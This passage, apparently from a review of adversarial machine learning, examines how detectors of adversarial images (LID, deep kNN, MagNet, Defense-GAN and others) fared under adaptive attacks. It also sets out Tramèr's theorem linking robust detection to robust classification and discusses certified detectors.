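Later designs did no better. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked Honeypot, Dense Layer Analysis, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector and SPAM with full knowledge of each defense. The attacks reduced classifier accuracy to 0% and every detector's AUROC to below 50%.

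### Detectors that count neighbours

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which measures how quickly the number of neighbours around an input grows with distance, at first seemed to resist attackers who knew about the detector. Ma and colleagues tried to fool the classifier and lower the LID score together, and never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues point out that this attack did not limit the size of the perturbation, so any failure meant that the search had got stuck. Without a limit, an attacker could turn the input into a real photograph of another class, which the detector should accept. The search failed because an input's current nearest neighbours poorly predict the neighbours it will have after it is perturbed.

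Athalye and colleagues found that an attacker could evade the LID detector without taking it into account. They generated adversarial inputs that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.015, about 4/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of these inputs, compared with 98% of clean ones. Their summary of results gives an accuracy of 5% at twice that budget, which is odd because a larger budget should make the attack easier, but the detector failed on either figure. They add that Ma and colleagues intended LID as a way to study adversarial inputs, not as a defence.

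Lu and colleagues also varied the confidence of the attack, and gave the LID detector a large advantage by training it on the same attack and confidence setting used in the test. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 89% of adversarial inputs at the lowest setting, K = 0, and 43% at K = 20. Detection was worse when they trained it on five settings at once, with rates below 45% for every attack they tried. At K = 0 the attack stops just past the decision boundary, so LID did best on inputs that a threshold on softmax confidence might also have caught.

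*GradID* (2025) builds on the finding that adversarial inputs have higher LID in hidden layers, but measures the intrinsic dimensionality of the network's gradients. The 2018 retests showed that the original gap in LID shrinks or disappears when attack confidence rises, so results on a standard attack are weak evidence for a detector of this kind until it has been tested at several confidence settings.

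Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours, which checks the labels of 75 neighbours in every layer, had also passed its designers' adaptive test. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) repeated that test on MNIST and then ran a stronger one in which the attacker had the training data, the network and the calibration set. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the method's accuracy was 88.9% under the designers' attack and 17.4% under the new one. The new attack reduced accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.3.

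The designers had attacked the method by trying to make an image resemble one particular image of another class in the first layer, hoping that the resemblance would carry through to later layers. An attacker doesn't need to match a particular image, because the method only counts the neighbours' labels. In an example from Sitawarin and Wagner, most of the attacked digit's neighbours in the first layer still had the correct label, but almost all of those in the last layer had the wrong one.

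Low credibility still revealed many of these attacks. Most of the adversarial digits had a credibility below 0.1, while about 55% of clean digits scored above 0.9. But rejecting everything below 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean digits from 98.8% to 91.2%, and still let through 28% of the adversarial inputs at a budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3. Sitawarin and Wagner did not try to raise credibility, so an attack that did would probably get more inputs through. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, their attack already reached a mean credibility of 0.38. They nonetheless consider credibility a more robust score than softmax confidence.

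The attack changed a few digits enough that a person might read them differently, such as a 4 whose open top had closed to make a 9. These arguably should not count against the detector.

The Mahalanobis distance has a similar weakness. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, it flagged every image until the attacker added a penalty for distance from the class means, though that test did not use ordinary adversarial inputs.

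### Autoencoders and generators

Meng and Chen relied on secret parameters and a random choice of autoencoder for each use to protect MagNet. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested it under those conditions. Their attacker knew the classifier and the design of the defence, but none of the defence's parameters, and trained substitute autoencoders. Adversarial inputs that fooled all of the substitutes also fooled the defender's autoencoders, with a success rate of 99% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, so choosing among autoencoders at random offered little protection. Mean distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

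They also broke APE-GAN, which uses a generative network to remove adversarial perturbations from inputs before classification. The network instead moved the attacked images farther from the originals, increasing the mean distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image its generator can produce. It relies on the same off-manifold assumption as the detectors, though it is not a detector itself. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's own outputs for digits that looked like the originals but that the classifier mislabelled. They found such digits for every image tested, with less than 50% more distortion than an attack on the unprotected classifier. A perfect reconstruction detector built on that generator would give these digits an error of zero.

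The real Defense-GAN was harder to attack than this ideal version because its search for the closest image was imprecise and often replaced such digits with different images. A different attack lowered its accuracy only to 55%. PixelDefend, a similar method for photographs, had a reported accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%.

Frosst and colleagues evaded their own capsule detector with an attack that took the detector into account. Evading it is harder than evading MagNet because the image reconstructed for the wrong class must resemble the input, but the decoder is differentiable, so an attacker can use the same kind of gradient-based search.

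Reconstruction error has the same weakness when used to detect AI-generated images. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (August 2026), Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer raised the reconstruction error of generated images with imperceptible changes. These changes substantially lowered the AUROC of three detectors at once.

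### What evasion costs the attacker

Defenders can reply that a detector is still useful if it forces attackers to make larger changes, and the retests partly support this. The last column below gives the root-mean-square change in pixel value as a share of the full range from black to white.

| Detector and dataset | Mean ℓ2 distortion without detector | With detector | Ratio | Typical change per value |
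|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kernel density, MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Dropout uncertainty, MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.8 | 13% |
| MagNet, MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 1.4 | 8% |
| Dropout uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about 5 | 2% |
| MagNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.8% |
| Network on hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.3 | 0.4% |

The changes come close to being visible only on the digits. The largest ratio in the table belongs to a CIFAR-10 detector, yet Carlini and Wagner describe the changes to those images as entirely imperceptible. Attacks on an unprotected photograph classifier need so little distortion that five times as much may still be tiny. Even a visible change helps only if a person looks at the input, which may never happen in an automated system.

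These figures are also upper limits on the distortion an attacker needs, since a better search could find a smaller one. Carlini and Wagner say they did not tune their attack on MagNet and expect that tuning would lower its distortion. Every attack in the table also aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any wrong label.

MagNet does help against an attacker limited to small changes. An attacker who can change a CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.30 in ℓ2 would fool the unprotected classifier on many images, but MagNet would stop a good number of these attacks. However, adversarial training already offers this kind of protection without a detector. In Athalye and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, an adversarially trained classifier kept 47% accuracy, compared with 5% for LID and 9% for PixelDefend.

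A detector may also increase the computing time an attack needs. Athalye and colleagues argue that this does not make a defence more robust, even if generating an adversarial input takes ten seconds instead of one. Their search through Defense-GAN's generator took 50,000 steps per digit and finished in under a minute. Running time might matter to someone attacking a live video stream, but someone preparing a single image can wait.

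### What the attacker does not know

Many real attackers will not have full knowledge of the detector, but the retests suggest that hiding its parameters achieves little. The attacker who targeted MagNet had none of its parameters, and the one who targeted kernel density had only 5% of the training images. For dropout uncertainty, adversarial inputs made against a copy trained on different data fooled the defender's version 90% of the time, and 98% with 15% more distortion. LID failed against an attacker who did not know it existed.

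These attackers could test their inputs on copies, so none of them had to query the defender's detector while preparing an attack, and limits on queries would not have stopped them. They knew which scheme the defender used, except in the case of LID. Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to send queries.

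Lu and colleagues tested attacks on a hidden classifier. They made adversarial inputs on one network and sent them to another, which a LID detector protected. They used the elastic-net attack, which favours changes with a small ℓ1 norm, at its highest confidence setting. The shares below are calculated from their detection and accuracy figures.

| Dataset | Fooled the classifier | Fooled the classifier and passed the detector |
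|---|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 98% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31% | 19% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier labeled more than two-thirds of the transferred images correctly without the detector's help, because the attacker did not know the classifier. Lu and colleagues' low detection rates there, from 1% to 23%, are therefore weaker evidence against the detector than they look. On each dataset, the detector stopped about a third of the attacks that fooled the classifier, but it had trained on the same attack at the same confidence setting, which a defender could not count on.

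So the reply holds best when the attacker knows neither the classifier nor the detector. Part of the protection in that case comes from the classifier being secret, and a defender who uses a publicly available network loses that part.

### Detection combined with adversarial training

A detector might be harder to evade if the underlying classifier were already robust, because the attacker would have less of the perturbation budget left for evading the detector. In *Deep Latent Defence*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on attacked images, then added encoders that map its early hidden layers to smaller latent spaces, where images of the same class lie close together. In each space, the detector finds the ten nearest training images and counts those whose label differs from the classifier's prediction. It rejects the input if the total is too high.

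Zizzo and colleagues at first also trained the encoders to help reconstruct the original image. They dropped this because it added little and a fully informed attacker could easily optimise over it.

They tested the defence against ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) and against an adaptive attack that also pushed the input towards training images of the wrong class. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on SVHN. An attacked image counts as handled if the classifier labels it correctly or the detector flags it. The last column is calculated from the other two and gives the share of wrong labels that the detector caught.

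| Dataset and attack | Handled by classifier alone | Handled with detector | Wrong labels caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, PGD | 91.2% | 97.6% | 72% |
| MNIST, adaptive | 92.7% | 95.6% | 40% |
| SVHN, PGD | 22.6% | 79.7% | 74% |
| SVHN, adaptive | 28.9% | 51.3% | 32% |

The detector still helped against the informed attacker, unlike most of the detectors above. Its false-positive rate was about 2% on MNIST and 10% on SVHN. Rejecting 10% of SVHN inputs at random would also catch 10% of the wrong labels and raise the figure from 28.9% to 36.0%, so that part of the gain is not evidence that the detector can recognise adversarial inputs. Some of the false positives were images that the classifier would have mislabelled anyway, and excluding them lowers the rates to 1% on MNIST and 6% on SVHN.

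How much to trust these gains depends on how strong the adaptive attack was, and there are reasons to think a stronger one exists. The attack tested here tried to evade the detector only with images that had already fooled the classifier, rather than pursuing both goals from the start. It also aimed for the centre of the wrong class, although evading the detector requires only that enough neighbours carry the wrong label. Papernot and McDaniel's own attack on their neighbour-based method had a similarly strict target, and Sitawarin and Wagner's replacement attack cut accuracy from 88.9% to 17.4%.

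The adaptive attack also stayed within an ℓ∞ budget, the kind of perturbation the classifier was trained on. Against Carlini and Wagner's fixed ℓ2 attack on SVHN, the classifier alone handled only 3.2% of images, and the detector raised this to 99.4%. Almost all the protection there came from the detector, so an adaptive ℓ2 attack would have been a more revealing test, but Zizzo and colleagues did not report one.

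Adding a second defence to adversarial training does not always help. When Athalye and colleagues combined PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier, the pair was no more robust than the classifier alone.

*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies adversarial training to the detector. It repeatedly generates inputs that evade the current detector and trains the detector to flag them. The training data therefore includes attacks designed to evade the detector, which LID and Mahalanobis detectors tuned on fixed attacks lack. But the exact optimization problem is intractable, so the method uses an approximate attack to generate these inputs, and a stronger attack could still find inputs missing from the training data.

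## A proof that ties detection to robust classification

Researchers can defeat only the detectors they retest, and someone can always propose another. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a limit that applies to all detectors, whether they threshold softmax confidence, a distance in a hidden layer or a reconstruction error. A detector that withstands every attack within a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2. Researchers know fairly well how robust the best classifiers are, so they can use this result to judge claims about detectors.

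The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one function f, which outputs either a label or ⊥, the symbol for rejection. For an image x with true label y, f fails if

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where d is the distance used to measure perturbations. The robust risk with detection is the probability of failure on a random image, and the robust accuracy with detection is one minus that risk. Rejecting an attacked image counts as a success, but rejecting a clean one counts as a failure. For a classifier that cannot reject, robust accuracy is simply the share of images for which every input within ε gets the right label.

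### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose f is a detector and x′ is an input that may have been attacked. Tramèr's classifier works as follows:

1. Run f on x′. If f accepts the input, return its label.
2. If f rejects x′, search the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that f accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Now take an image x on which f does not fail, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2 to x′. The proof has one case for each step:

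- **f accepts x′.** Since x′ is within ε of x, the label must be correct.
- **f rejects x′, and the search finds an accepted input u.** By the triangle inequality, d(x, u) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, u) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. So u is also within ε of x, and its label must be correct.
- **The search finds nothing.** This cannot happen, because the clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x′, and f accepts it.

The classifier works without access to x, because any accepted input within ε/2 of x′ has the right label. Its robust accuracy at ε/2 is therefore at least as high as the detector's robust accuracy at ε. Its clean accuracy is also at least as high as the detector's, since step 1 copies every label the detector gives.

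A one-dimensional example shows why the distance halves. Suppose the clean image is the number 0, and the detector labels everything from −1 to 1 "panda", labels everything from 9 upward "gibbon", and rejects all other numbers. It is robust at ε = 8. If the attacker moves the image to 4, the classifier searches from 0 to 8 and finds only the label "panda", which is correct. If the attacker moves it to 6, the detector still rejects it, but the classifier searches from 2 to 10, finds only the label "gibbon", and gets the image wrong.

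Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the closest valid message, so 010 becomes 000. In the theorem, clean images correspond to valid messages, adversarial inputs to corrupted messages, and the perturbation norm to the number of flipped bits.

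### From a classifier to a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on an input x′ and rejects x′ if any input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose the classifier is robust on x and the attacker moves x to x′, at most ε away. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier mislabels x′, the halfway point has a different label, and the detector rejects x′.

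Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between two images. Such a point always exists for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but it may not exist when distance is the number of changed pixels. For example, if two images differ in three pixels, no point is within 1.5 of both.

The conversion lowers clean accuracy. The detector rejects a correctly labelled clean image if the classifier's label changes anywhere within ε/2 of it, so the detector's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. For example, a classifier with 94% clean accuracy and 75% robust accuracy at 8/255 would yield a detector with 75% robust accuracy at 16/255, but clean accuracy would fall to 75%.

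This detector also needs an exhaustive search, but practical approximations exist. Chen and colleagues' rejection rule searches a small region around each input for a change of label. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) uses a classifier whose label can often be proved constant within the budget, and flags any input for which the proof fails. The proof must fail for an adversarial input, because the original image lies within the budget and has a different label. The method is therefore guaranteed to flag every adversarial input within the budget, but it also flags some clean images.

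### Why an impractical classifier is informative

Tramèr calls the constructed classifier inefficient because of the search in step 2. With ε = 8/255, the search covers changes of up to 4/255, so each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine settings. That makes about 10²⁹³¹ candidate images. A gradient-based search would be much faster, but it might miss the accepted inputs. Any accepted input it did find with the wrong label would be a successful attack on the detector, since that input is within ε of the original.

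Tramèr argues that the result is surprising even with unlimited computation, because nobody knows how to use that computation to produce a very robust classifier. The construction doesn't change the trained detector or need more training data, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation does. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, on an artificial task with normally distributed classes, greater robustness requires more data regardless of the available computation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the errors come from failing to generalise to new images.

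This part of the argument is unproven. Researchers have constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but is infeasible to compute. Tramèr considers these tasks unnatural because human vision copes with small changes to photographs, so some efficient method must exist. If he is right, a detector that implies a far more robust classifier than any known is either a breakthrough in classification or less robust than its designers believe.

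The theorem also extends known limits on classifiers to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues showed that, on certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. A detector must be robust at 2ε to yield a classifier robust at ε, so a detector with the same clean accuracy is subject to the same limit at 2ε, not at ε/2, as Tramèr's paper states. Proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not extend to detectors, because the classifier constructed from a detector is itself hard to compute.

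### What published detection rates imply

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Some of the papers reported a robust error directly. For the others, Tramèr calculated a lower bound:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (clean error + missed attacks + false positives)

A detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021), for example, had a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 20%, it missed at most 19% of attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4. The bound is

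1 − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%

The theorem then implies that a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy exists at a budget of 2, while the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. The bound is cautious because it counts a clean image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it. Tramèr left out papers that reported only AUROC, which is not enough for this calculation.

The table shows ten of the 14 detectors. Five come from work not covered earlier: an anomaly detector by Miller and colleagues, a statistical test by Roth and colleagues, a generative classifier by Li and colleagues, an attribution-based method by Jha and colleagues, and NIC by Ma and Liu, which checks for expected patterns inside the network.

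| Dataset | Detector | Claimed budget ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 in Tramèr's comparison |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | LID | ℓ2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | ℓ2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller and colleagues | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram and colleagues | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | NIC | ℓ∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
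| CIFAR-10 | Roth and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis distance | ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li and colleagues | ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Jha and colleagues | ℓ∞, 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | ℓ∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. The exceptions were the detectors of Roth and colleagues and of Jha and colleagues.

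Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as estimates of the worst case. Lee and colleagues, for example, never claimed that the Mahalanobis distance would catch 81% of everything an attacker could try. The gap between 81% and 59% is therefore better evidence that the attacks they tested were far from the worst case than that they made a false claim. The later breaks of LID and kernel density support the same conclusion.

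Raghuram and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, but their results still look too good. On MNIST they used an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often replace a 4 with a genuine 9, which the detector ought to accept. Yet their figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 74%, so their attack must have missed some easy successes.

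### The same comparisons today

Classifiers have improved since 2022, so some of the implied accuracies could be less remarkable now. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models on RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests classifiers with a standard set of strong attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 75.28% accurate under attack and 93.6% accurate on clean images. It uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a network's activations after training.

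RobustBench does not test at the budgets in Tramèr's comparison, but a classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. That settles several cases:

- The Mahalanobis distance implied 81% at 10/255. No listed classifier exceeds 75.28% even at 8/255, so the comparison still holds. It also holds for Li and colleagues' detector, which implied 80% at 13/255.
- NIC implied 96% at 2/255. By Bunzel's figures, no classifier in this category exceeds about 95.2% even on clean images, so this comparison holds too.
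- Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implied 76% on ImageNet at 5/255. Bunzel puts the listed ImageNet classifiers at 26% to 64% at 4/255, so the implied accuracy is still out of reach.
- NIC also implied 68% on ImageNet at 1/255, compared with 55% for the best classifier at the time. A classifier with 64% at four times that budget may well exceed 68% at 1/255, so this comparison probably no longer holds.

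The ℓ2 cases are harder to decide. RobustBench uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, while the ℓ2 comparisons in the table need budgets of 1.35 to 2. Kernel density's lead was only seven points, and newer classifiers may have closed it. At ℓ∞ 8/255, the best robust accuracy has risen by almost nine points since *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reported it as 66.6%. RobustBench has no MNIST category, so it has no newer figure to compare with LID's 99%.

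### Certified detectors

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison, because their robust accuracy comes from a proof instead of from attacks that may have been too weak. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, built a certified detector by giving the classifier an additional output class, "abstain". Let z_y be the logit of the true class, z_a that of the abstain class and z_k that of a wrong class. The image is certified if, for every wrong class k,

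min over all perturbations within the budget of max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0

No perturbation can then raise a wrong class above both the true class and the abstain class.

Computing the exact minimum is too slow for large networks, so the method uses interval bound propagation, which computes a range that contains every value each neuron could take. If two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that multiplies them by 2 and −1 and adds the results must output a value between 0.2 and 0.8. The next layer's ranges are computed from these. The ranges tend to be too wide because the method ignores how neurons' values depend on one another. It can therefore fail to certify a safe image, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

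Tramèr compared this detector with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-10:

| Detector's ℓ∞ budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures closely match the theorem's factor of two, but there are only two pairs. The theorem is also less restrictive for certified accuracy, where unlimited computation helps. For example, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every input within the budget.

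In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) later replaced the single abstain class with several, raising certified accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST. At first the network assigned all adversarial inputs to a few of the new classes and left the others unused, so they added a training term that encourages it to use them all.

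An extra layer could merge the abstain classes into one without changing any decision, but it would widen the ranges. In a small example with 400 points, interval bounds failed to certify 13 points for a two-layer network with two abstain classes, and 21 for a three-layer network with one. Some of the gain therefore comes from making the network easier to certify. If the full gain carried over to the 37% detector, the result would exceed the 39% in the table. That would be consistent with the theorem, which would then imply only that an inefficient certified classifier exists with the same accuracy at 4/255. The best uncertified classifier in Tramèr's comparison already had 79% accuracy there.

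### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem can show that a detector's result is implausible, but breaking that detector still requires finding an attack. A detector can catch fixed attacks without meeting the theorem's condition, so the theorem doesn't rule out success against them.

Rejection can still be useful under the theorem. A classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 implies a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, while the best classifier without rejection reached only 66.6% at 8/255 in 2023. A practical detector could in principle close much of that gap without implying a breakthrough in robust classification.

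The proof works only for distances that obey the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover adversarial patches as researchers usually measure them. A patch attack changes one connected block of pixels, and its size is the number of pixels in the block. Suppose an attacker puts a 25-pixel patch in the top left corner, and the search in step 2 finds an accepted image by changing 25 pixels in the bottom right. That image differs from the original in two separate blocks, which no single 50-pixel patch could cover, so the detector's guarantee against 50-pixel patches doesn't apply to that image.

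Palumbo and colleagues changed a different assumption by using transduction, in which the defender sees a whole batch of test inputs, some possibly attacked, before choosing a classifier for them. They combined this with Tramèr's conversion from classifier to detector. If the data allow a perfectly robust classifier at 2ε, transduction alone can handle attacks up to ε, and the combination up to 3ε. However, the construction is inefficient and may fail to find a suitable classifier. A practical algorithm based on it had 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is below the 79% mark, so it would not be suspicious even if Tramèr's theorem applied.

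Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, proved a related equivalence that needs neither a computationally heavy search nor a perturbation budget. They compare detection, in which the defender flags inputs that the model gets wrong, with mitigation, in which the defender must either return a correct answer or flag the input. A defender who can mitigate can also detect, by flagging any input on which the mitigated label differs from the model's. The converse is easy because mitigation still allows rejection, so a defender who can detect can return the model's label for every unflagged input. Tramèr's classifier must always give an answer, so the new result does not reduce the computation its search requires.

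The equivalence depends on each input having only one correct label, since otherwise the defender would wrongly flag differences between correct answers. For generative tasks, which allow many correct answers, Gluch and Goldwasser constructed an example in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, under certain cryptographic assumptions.
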